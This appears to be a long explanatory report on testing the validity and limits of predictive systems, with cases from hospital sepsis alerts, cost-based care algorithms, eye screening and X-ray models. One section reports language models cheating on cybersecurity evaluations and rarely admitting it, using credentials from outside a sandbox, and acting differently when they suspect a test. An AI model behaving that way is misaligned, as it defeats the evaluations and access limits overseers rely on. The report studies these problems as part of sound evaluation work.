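Health officials can sometimes act on a case count without knowing how many infections it represents. If 1,000 people test positive for a disease, there may be 10,000 infections, of which clinics detect a tenth, or 2,000, of which they detect half. Officials don't need to know which is true if the same response makes sense in both cases.

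Leaving something out of a model can also change what its weights mean. Mukundan and colleagues imagine a university that predicts students' marks from their test scores and treats the prediction as a measure of academic potential. Suppose that marks (Y) depend on the test score (X₁) and on the quality of the student's school (X₂):

Y = α + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + ε

Here α is a constant, β₁ and β₂ are weights, and ε is variation that neither input predicts. If the university leaves out school quality and fits marks to test scores alone, the weight on the test score becomes

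b₁ = β₁ + β₂ × Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁)

The covariance, Cov, measures how much test scores and school quality rise together, and the variance, Var, measures how spread out test scores are. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the average rise in school quality that goes with one extra test point.

Suppose β₁ is 0.3, β₂ is 2, the covariance is 10 and the variance is 100. Then b₁ is 0.3 + 2 × (10/100), or 0.5. Two applicants 20 points apart on the test have predicted marks 10 points apart, but the gap would be 6 if they had gone to equally good schools. The other 4 points come from schooling. An admissions officer who reads all 10 points as a difference in ability gives well-taught applicants credit for the quality of their schools.

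Adding school quality would make the forecasts more accurate, but they still would not measure potential. If two applicants had the same test score, the one from the worse school would now get the lower predicted mark. That forecast may be correct for a university that offers no extra help, but it is a poor reason to think the applicant has less capacity to learn.

### Health costs and eye disease

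American health systems used a commercial algorithm to pick patients with complex needs for a programme of extra care, including dedicated nurses and more appointments. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, on the reasoning that sicker people cost more. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital with their diagnoses, laboratory results, blood pressure and later costs.

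The score worked as a forecast of costs, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same. But at the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They attribute this to obstacles to getting care and to Black patients' experience of the health system, including discrimination and distrust. In a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill, which raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

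Doctors reviewed patients with scores above the 55th percentile, but their review corrected little. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

The researchers then trained new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs, and 26.7 percent when it predicted chronic conditions. The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it tried predicting a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84 percent.

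Ordinary accuracy checks would have missed this, because they compare predictions with the outcome in the data. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) warns that an algorithm can pass such checks by accurately predicting a substitute, yet be invalid for the intended target. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the algorithm would also have passed a conventional check of construct validity. That is plausible if the check tests only whether costs rise with illness overall, which they do. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing costs with illness separately for Black and white patients.

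Diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can blind people with diabetes, is a better target. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) trained a model on photographs of the back of the eye to find cases that needed closer attention. At least seven ophthalmologists graded each test image, and their majority verdict was taken as the right answer. When set to miss as few cases as possible, the model found 97.5 percent of the cases in one set of photographs and 96.1 percent in another.

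The claim about retinopathy is better grounded than the one about health need, though the cost forecasts were accurate too. Retinopathy leaves visible signs in the photograph, and the model predicts what a doctor looks for there. The threshold also matches guidelines, which recommend closer follow-up once the disease is moderate. Some measurement problems remain, because ophthalmologists do not always agree and had to infer swelling at the centre of the retina from nearby deposits.

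Gulshan and colleagues left testing the model's performance in clinics to later research. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a sample of 4,537 patients after the system had screened more than 600,000. The system graded 97 percent of the severe cases as severe and the rest as moderate, so all of them got a referral. The sample excluded images on which three graders could not agree, which may make the system look more accurate than it is. The system could not grade about a fifth of all photographs and a third of the photographs from patients over 60. It referred these patients to a doctor, so the results for severe cases cover only photographs clear enough to grade.

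### A Validity Case for the hiring model

Mukundan and colleagues propose that organisations record all this in a document called a Validity Case. The developer supplies evidence of what the system can do, the deployer justifies using it locally, and an assessor judges whether the evidence supports the claim. The table lists their seven questions, slightly reworded, with brief answers for an imaginary call centre that wants to use the retention model.

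| Question | Answer for the hiring model |
|---|---|
| What claim will support the decision? | Applicants with low scores are less likely than others to stay a year. The score does not measure diligence. |
| Do the records support that meaning? | Partly. They show who left, but mix resignations with dismissals and omit everyone the firm turned down. |
| What could undermine the inference? | Low pay or bad supervision at some sites may explain the early departures. |
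| Why does the evidence apply here? | It may not. The firm has tested the model only on people it hired under its old process. |
| What reliance does the evidence justify? | No automatic rejection. The firm may run a trial in which scores do not affect who gets a job. |
| Who must answer a challenge? | A named manager who can examine the evidence, disregard a score and reverse a rejection. |
| When must reliance change? | When the firm changes the model, its pay or its recruitment, or when complaints show a pattern. The same manager can suspend use. |

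The word "diligence" would also have to come out of rejection letters and managers' guidance, since a restriction that appears only in technical documents may not change what anyone does. An applicant who left a job to care for a parent could use the case to argue that past employees are a poor comparison. The applicant would only have to give the manager a reason to look again, not prove a different probability of staying.

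### Costs, assessors and job interviews

Mukundan and colleagues do not estimate the cost of their proposal, and they acknowledge that it still needs testing. Withdrawing an unsupported claim about character costs almost nothing, and checking a substitute measure can be inexpensive if records of the real target exist. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* needed a sample of only 1,024 patients, 3 percent of the available data, to identify health costs as a worse outcome to predict than chronic conditions. A hiring trial is more expensive because the firm has to employ people it would otherwise have rejected and follow them for a year. Checks after deployment add further expense, and Brant and colleagues describe theirs as costly.

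Finding a competent assessor may be harder than paying for one. The assessor has to understand the work, see the evidence and be independent of the people who want the system approved. A small firm that buys its model from a vendor may have nobody like that. Assessors can't rely on a universal accuracy threshold, so they have to judge how much evidence is enough for a given harm. Mukundan and colleagues want researchers to find out, among other things, whether two assessors would reach the same verdict.

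They also hold human procedures to the same standard, and many job interviews would not meet it. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports an average correlation with later job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews, which follow a set format, and 0.19 for unstructured ones, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in performance that each type accounts for, about 18 percent and 4 percent. Results vary so much between settings that in some, unstructured interviews do not predict performance at all.

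A manager who decides after a half-hour interview that someone lacks diligence would struggle to answer most of the questions in the table. An interview lets the applicant explain a career gap on the spot, and one manager's mistaken impression does not affect the applicant's chances at every branch of the firm, as a shared score might. But an employer that drops the model and returns to informal interviews could have weaker evidence for its rejections.

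## Testing where a system fails

Once a deployer has written down what it will rely on a system's output for, it can look for the system's limits. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the fewest resources. A hospital can compare a model's scores with the outcomes in its own records, break the results down by type of patient and ward, and then try inputs that are rare in those records. After that, it can check whether the model adds anything to what doctors already do, and run it on current patients with the scores hidden from staff. The scores should not affect anyone's treatment until the hospital has finished these tests.

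### The deployer's own cases

About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis, an extreme response to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. More than half of American hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems. The company built a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Epic reported that the model ranked patients with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

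In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation, a test of the model on patients from outside the hospitals that supplied its training data. They analyzed 38,455 stays at their own hospital from 2018 and 2019, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. The AUC was 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model flagged 6,971 stays, almost one in five, but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or two in three. Only 12 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis. Even if staff had responded only to each patient's first alert, they would have needed to examine eight people to find one case.

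The two AUCs differ because Epic and the hospital defined sepsis differently. Epic counted patients whom hospitals had billed for sepsis, and dated its onset from when a clinician ordered antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model trained this way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, but Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said "we know that clinicians miss sepsis". Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study and argued that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more cases, and it could not improve the AUC, which covers every threshold.

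Testing a system in one hospital does not show how well it will work in others. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the same model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems, each of which had retrained it. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. The new version is clearly better, and the 2021 figures do not apply to it, but more than 100 organisations were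 still using the old version in August 2025.

The hospitals also needed very different alert thresholds. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set its threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients.

A deployer needs to set aside some records for this kind of test, because a model may do well on the cases it learned from and badly on new ones. *We're Not Done Yet*, a guide to AI failures from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, notes that some government agencies gave their data to a vendor and forgot to hold any back.

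### Why most alerts can be wrong

At a given threshold, an alert's sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other cases that it does not flag. The chance that a particular alert is right depends on both figures and on how common the condition is.

Suppose an alert has 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity, and 1 percent of patients have the condition. Of 10,000 patients, 100 have it, and the alert flags 90 of them. It also flags 5 percent of the 9,900 healthy patients, which is 495 people. That makes 585 alerts, of which 90, or about 15 percent, are right. In general,

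share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If 10 percent of patients had the condition, two in three alerts from the same system would be correct. A developer that tests the system on a sample with unusually many sick people will therefore report a higher share of correct alerts than an ordinary ward would get.

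In the study by Wong and colleagues, when the second version of Epic's model was set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of the visits it flagged involved sepsis. Those percentages count each visit once, but a patient whose score stays high can trigger repeated alerts. If every alert is counted, a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

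Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, show how much results can depend on the evaluation method. They tested the second version of the model, without retraining, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. The AUC was 0.86 when they counted by patient, with six false alerts for every true one, but 0.62 when they counted by prediction, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Counting by patient gives better results because it judges a patient with sepsis by the highest score in the eight hours before onset. A false alarm two days earlier isn't counted, even though a nurse had to respond to it.

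Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, a common remedy for alert overload, reduced the AUC to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues think this is because patients who develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early on, which suppresses the later, correct alert. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing to reduce the burden, though they point out that it can't make the alerts more accurate. A hospital that plans to silence alerts should test the model with the silencing switched on.

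Whether one correct alert in seven is good enough depends on what happens to the other six patients. A brief visit from a nurse does them little harm. The harm was greater when the British government used voice recognition in 2014 to look for fraud in an English test that some immigrants had to pass. MITRE reports that officials did not understand how high the error rate was and that undertrained employees checked the flagged recordings. The government cancelled thousands of visas and deported people in error.

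### Groups and conditions

An overall accuracy of 95 percent can hide an accuracy of 60 percent for a group that makes up 5 percent of cases. The table shows the arithmetic for 10,000 cases.

| | Cases | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 500 | 200 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 300 | 96.8% |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 95% |

The group makes up 5 percent of cases, and the system gets 40 percent of those wrong. If its accuracy on the group fell from 60 to 50 percent, overall accuracy would drop by only half a point, which would look like noise.

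A breakdown should use the measures that matter for the decision, because one measure may look fine while another does not. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, the sepsis model was better at ranking patients by risk among those under 34 (AUC 0.87) than among those over 69 (AUC 0.75). Yet at the threshold Epic recommended for a first evaluation, it caught only 35 percent of sepsis cases among the younger patients, compared with 67 percent among the older ones. Younger patients' scores were mostly low, so few of them reached the threshold even when they had sepsis. Among older patients without sepsis, the model wrongly flagged about a third. A separate threshold for each age group might help both. The figure for younger patients is based on only 54 cases, so a hospital would want more data before acting on it.

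Where staff use a model can matter as much as the patient. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found an AUC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They attribute the decline to the fact that almost everyone in intensive care is gravely ill, which makes high-risk patients harder to distinguish from the rest. The AUC also depended on the definition of sepsis, and was 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85 for three commonly used definitions.

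If testers check every combination of age, sex, ethnicity, ward and time of day, they can end up with a hundred small groups, and the system will seem to do badly on a few of them by chance. It is better to list in advance the groups where there is some reason to expect trouble, and to check any surprise on fresh cases.

### Unusual and shifted inputs

A hospital's records mostly contain ordinary, complete cases, so testers have to create unusual or incomplete ones to learn how a system handles them. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* recommends testing image models on scans badly distorted by metal implants and on anatomy unlike anything in the training data. For a risk score, the test case might be a file with half its fields empty, or a weight in pounds where the system expects kilograms. The tester checks whether the system gives a sensible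 answer, declines to answer, or produces an ordinary-looking number that is wrong.

Missing data seriously limits the sepsis model. During a patient's first hour in hospital, the second version can't produce a reliable score without a blood count. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis by then and had no blood count. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The published AUCs therefore don't cover them, and a hospital with a slow laboratory will have more such patients.

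To test for distribution shift, a deployer can also score cases from a later year or another site and see whether accuracy falls. If the system passes every test, it still matters how many tests there were. Suppose it handles 300 cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, and the cases are independent, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

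p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If a system passes 300 tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, it would make about 500 errors in 50,000 decisions. When no test fails, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives the approximate upper bound, so lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

The bound is much looser for a small group. If only 15 of the 300 cases came from a group, finding no failures among them is compatible with a failure rate of 18 percent for that group. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, and thirty rewordings of each of ten questions are closer to ten tests than to 300. The bound applies only to cases drawn from the same mix as the tests, so it doesn't limit failures among cases that the tester never thought to include.

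### Comparison with current practice

A model can be fairly accurate and still add nothing to what staff already know. In the 2021 study, only 183 patients with sepsis both triggered an alert and had not received antibiotics in time. The model flagged 6,971 stays, so staff would have had to look into 38 of them to find one patient the alert might have helped.

A second study, of 77,000 patients at the same hospital, suggests a reason. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reports that the model's first version gave patients with sepsis higher scores than other patients 87 percent of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole stay. The figure fell to 62 percent when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 percent when they counted only scores from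 before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up signs in the record that a doctor was already worried. Testing such a model on complete records would overstate its ability to detect sepsis early.

The second version has done better on this comparison, though not in every study. When Wong and colleagues used only scores from before doctors first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test ordered when they suspect sepsis), the AUC fell by 0.03 at most. Dutta and colleagues found no drop when they used only scores from before the first blood culture, but the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate test.

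A warning may not make patients better off, even if it comes several hours ahead of the doctors. To show that it does, researchers need to compare outcomes with and without the system, ideally in a randomised trial. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting that Epic's model improves outcomes. In that study, the odds of dying from sepsis were 44 percent lower after alerts began, but it identified patients by billing codes, and staff watching for sepsis may record more mild cases.

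Regulatory approval does not mean that a device has been tested for clinical effectiveness. HealthDay (2026) reported that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised 1,357 AI medical devices by December 2025, and that researchers found only three had undergone such an evaluation. A hospital that buys one of the others is relying on evidence of accuracy, not of clinical effectiveness.

### Silent trials

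In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases as it would in normal use, but the people making decisions do not see its outputs, so nobody's treatment changes. The deployer can later compare the outputs with what happened. This can reveal faults that tests on stored records miss.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of a model at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which children would need surgery for an obstruction. It had an AUC of 0.90 on a randomly chosen fifth of the original images. From August to December 2020, a research team ran it on new patients without telling the clinicians what it predicted. Its AUC was 0.50, and it classified every kidney as obstructed.

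The team considered three possible causes of the poor result: the new patients were younger, more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, and the images looked different. Adjusting for age and side raised the AUC to just 0.51. The problem was mostly the file format, because the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs too, the AUC rose to about 0.85. They then retrained the model on both sets and ran a second silent trial, in which it reached 0.91. The original test could not have revealed this problem because it used a random split of one archive.

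Kwong and colleagues also broke down the second trial's results by sex, side of the body, ultrasound machine and postcode. The model caught more than 90 percent of obstructed kidneys in every group that had any, including all six in girls. But six successes out of six are compatible with a miss rate of up to 39 percent, and the true bound is higher because the trial's 75 obstructed kidneys came from only 28 children and so included repeat scans.

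A silent trial also shows how much work a system will create. At Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the Boston area, Dutta and colleagues ran the sepsis model silently on 198,494 visits. They found that the threshold with the best balance between missed cases and false alarms would flag 21 percent of visits. The hospitals could decide whether they had enough staff to respond to that many alerts before any nurse received one.

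A silent trial is hard to run after launch. The hospitals in Wong and colleagues' study already depended on sepsis alerts and could not switch them off. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient becomes more likely to meet the study's definition of sepsis, which includes those orders. The alert then appears correct. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

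Silent trials vary widely. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published examples from 2015 to 2025 but no formal guidelines for running them. Most reported an AUC or similar statistics, but far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians at the site established about the patients. A silent trial also cannot show how people respond to an output, because nobody sees it. Testing that requires a further, closely supervised stage with real users.

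### Why "it cannot do this" is hard to establish for a language model

Unlike a sepsis model, which takes a fixed set of inputs and returns a number, a language model accepts any text. When it fails at a task, the cause may be the wording of the request, a missing tool or too little time. Even a hundred failures therefore show only that the model did not do the task under those conditions, and a single success would disprove the claim that it cannot.

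In spring 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could break into two simulated computer networks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that, about a month after the launch, a newer build became the first model to complete the harder of the two, succeeding in three out of ten attempts. A report in April that Mythos Preview could not do this would have been wrong in May, even though the product's name had not changed. The institute also capped some of its tests at 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and expects that models would do better with more.

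Language models' abilities are also uneven. A person who can review a scientific literature and carry out the analysis can usually be trusted to recognise an original idea in the field, but the same is not true of a language model. In tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, scientists found it highly capable at reviewing literature and at computation but poor at judging which ideas were new. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes these results from Anthropic's report on the model. The scientists also had trouble with the products and tools around the model, so some of their difficulties may have had little to do with its ability. Mowshowitz's earlier post, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, calls such abilities "jagged" and adds that a different model may work better with different surrounding software. Success at one task is therefore weak evidence of success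 at a similar one, and deployers need to test each task they plan to rely on.

Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare models, can overstate a model's ability. The UK institute ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each, and all five sometimes cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Some looked up answers online or probed the testing software for clues, so their scores overstate what they can do without such shortcuts. Mukundan and colleagues describe a subtler version, in which the writers of a language test left patterns that give away the answers. A deployer should read a sample of the transcripts as well as the score. Asking the models is not enough, because the five in the UK tests acknowledged their cheating and called it wrong less than half the time.

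Testers may not know which model produced an answer. Anthropic also sells the model behind Mythos 5.2 as Fable 5.2, which has stricter safeguards. When these block a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older model answers instead, so a laboratory that tests Fable on biology questions could be recording the older model's limits. An update to the safeguards could also change the results even if both models stayed the same. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing.

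Testing language models poses a further difficulty that the sepsis studies did not face, because a model may behave differently when something in its input suggests a test. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to restrict what a program can reach. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of them, compared with 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 percent for Mythos 5. The decline may reflect rapid progress, but Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also stated more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

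cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much its models' behaviour changes, or in which direction, when they suspect a test. The company's investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and in 43 percent of audit transcripts they judged that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice. For three earlier models, the share was between 32 and 36 percent. If suspicion makes a model more careful, the tests understate the risk in ordinary use.

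A deployer can reduce the problem by testing with genuine requests from its own files, typos included, because invented scenarios are easier to recognise as tests. It can also run the same request with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the answers. A silent trial on real work is better still. None of this guarantees that the model will behave the same way later. But the deployer usually needs to know only whether the model does a particular job reliably with the prompt, tools and budget that staff will use, which is much easier to test than whether the model is incapable of something.

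### What a statement of limits should include

A statement of limits needs to specify all these conditions, because the answer depends on them. Doctors can then use the statement, and engineers can tell when it no longer applies. For the sepsis model at Michigan, it might read: "Version 2 was retrained on our records and tested on 32,642 visits between November 2024 and March 2025. With the threshold at 14, it flags 60 percent of the sepsis cases it can score, and 13 percent of flagged visits involve sepsis. It gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count."

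For a language model, the statement should also record the exact version, the prompt, the tools, the spending limit, the number of attempts, the safeguards in force, and any sign that the model identified the exercise as a test. A year later, someone could repeat the test from a statement like "On 3 November this version missed the termination clause in 14 of 200 contracts, working from scanned pages without a search tool", but not from "It can't read our contracts".

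## Using explanations to find a model's weaknesses

Tests show how often a system fails on the chosen cases, but rarely why. They can also miss a model's reliance on a spurious signal, an input pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that test cases often contain the same signals. Developers use explanations to look for such faults. According to *Explainability*, a chapter of an online machine learning textbook, debugging is by far the most common use of explanations.

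### Four kinds of explanation

Suppose a bank's model estimates a loan applicant's risk of default at 60 percent. If the model is interpretable, an analyst can follow its steps and see where the 60 percent comes from. *Explainability* describes an interpretable scorecard that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. It gives points for five factors, such as being under 40 or having any prior arrest, and compares the total with a threshold. A judge can check by hand that race plays no part, and this check covers every possible case.

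The other kinds are post-hoc explanations. A feature attribution method takes a model and one case and returns a number for each input. It either changes the inputs and records how the output changes, or uses the model's internals to calculate how sensitive the output is to each input. For an image, the numbers form a heat map, called a saliency map, of the pixels that mattered most. LIME, a well-known method, creates many variants of the case, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to variants closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. SHAP, which has largely replaced LIME, uses the Shapley values described below.

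A counterfactual explanation method searches for a small change to a case's inputs that would make the model produce a different, specified outcome. For example, it might show that a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant had owed $4,000 less. Usually many changes would work, so the method or its user has to choose among them. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a woman whom a bank would have approved if she were a man. That counterfactual is more useful to an auditor than one about her income.

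Methods that explain by similar examples take a case and return past cases from the training records. Some pick the borrowers who most resemble the applicant. Others estimate how the output would change if the developer retrained the model without a given record, and list the records with the most influence. If those records contain mistyped debts, the team has found a fault in the data.

### A Shapley calculation

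Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings according to what each player contributed. In an attribution, the inputs are the players. Suppose the loan model has two inputs, income and debt, and predicts a risk of 20 percent with neither known, 30 percent with income alone, 40 percent with debt alone and 60 percent with both. Software usually replaces an unknown input with values from other applicants and averages the predictions.

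The contribution of income depends on when it becomes known. If income comes first, it raises the risk from 20 to 30 percent. If debt comes first, income raises it from 40 to 60 percent. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

income = ½ × [(30 − 20) + (60 − 40)] = 15 points

debt = ½ × [(40 − 20) + (60 − 30)] = 25 points

The two values, 15 points for income and 25 for debt, add up to the 40-point difference between the starting 20 percent and the final 60 percent. On their own, income and debt add only 10 and 20 points. The other 10 points arise only from the combination, and the calculation splits them equally. A model that predicted 35 percent from income alone and 45 percent from debt alone, and simply added the two effects, would give the same attribution. An analyst who suspects that the bank's model treats people with low incomes and high debts too harshly therefore could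 not confirm it from these two values.

With more inputs, the method averages over every order in which they could become known. A model with 46 inputs has about 70 trillion combinations of known and unknown inputs, so software has to approximate the average.

The 25 points describe the model, not the applicant's finances. Martens and colleagues distinguish why a system refused someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy. An attribution explains only the refusal. Someone needs to know about lending to judge whether the system's reason is a fault.

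### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of patients, they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler model with readable weights. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients.

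The reason was that a third, readable model had learned a rule that patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die of pneumonia. The researchers took the rule to doctors at their next meeting, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana's own account. The doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted asthma patients with pneumonia at once, often straight to intensive care, and this care brought their death rate below average. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the care that had lowered their death rate.

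Testing the model on held-out patients could not have exposed this problem. Those patients had received the same care, so a model with the asthma rule predicted their deaths well. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the rule too. They knew how to remove it, for instance by retraining without asthma patients, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received unusually intensive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

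Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with records of 14,199 patients, about 11 percent of whom had died. They trained a generalized additive model on 9,847 of them and tested it on the other 4,352. Such a model adds up separate contributions:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆) + pair terms

Here p is the probability of death, β₀ is a constant, and each x is one of 46 facts about the patient. Each f is a curve that doctors can view on a graph. The curve for age runs from about −0.25 for patients under 50 to 0.35 for those over 85. The scale is logarithmic, so the difference of 0.6 multiplies the odds of dying by about 1.8. The model also includes ten terms for pairs of facts, such as age and cancer, which doctors can view as heat maps.

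The asthma pattern appeared again. The graphs also showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain apparently lowering the risk, which had gone unnoticed in the earlier project. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more intensive care. From the heart-rate graph, they found that the records contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered every normal rate as zero. A hospital that entered the actual rates would be giving the model values absent from its training data.

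Doctors can repair such a model by flattening a graph or redrawing it. The readable model was also slightly more accurate than the alternatives the researchers trained. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two models that people can't read. But the same approach produced a hospital readmission model with more than 4,000 terms, which the researchers could illustrate only with a few terms for each of three patients.

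The study shows that experts can find a dangerous pattern in a readable model. It does not show how many patients the pattern would have harmed, because the hospitals never used the neural networks. Whether the pattern is a fault depends on what the model is used for. In the talk slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) describes the unrepaired model as good for health insurers but not for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they normally get.

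### COVID-19 and the letters on an X-ray

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported models that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. A University of Washington team suspected a problem before examining the models, according to a news article from the university's computer science department (Allen School, 2021). Developers had taken X-rays of infected patients from one collection and uninfected patients from another. Any difference between the collections, such as how patients stood or how staff labelled the images, would therefore indicate which patients were infected.

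DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models to detect COVID-19 in radiographs. The infected cases came from a collection of 408 images from scientific publications and websites, and the uninfected ones from a collection of 112,120 images from a single American hospital. The models did well on held-out images from these collections but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Models trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the original collections, even though all of the Spanish images came from one region.

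The team then used saliency maps to find out what the models relied on. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the edges of the image or the letters that hospital staff add to mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers also trained neural networks to create a kind of counterfactual by turning an uninfected patient's X-ray into one resembling an infected patient's, and the reverse. The networks changed the lungs, as a doctor would expect, but they also changed the letters and the edges.

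To check these findings, the researchers swapped the letters between the X-rays of an infected patient and an uninfected one. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected one. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size showed that changes this large were very unlikely to be due to chance.

The Spanish images had already shown that something was wrong, and the explanations helped identify what it was. They also cast doubt on the models' remaining performance. Neural networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at unfamiliar hospitals too, so a model might use these as clues there. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of the disease. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent, though at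 least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, possibly only for research.

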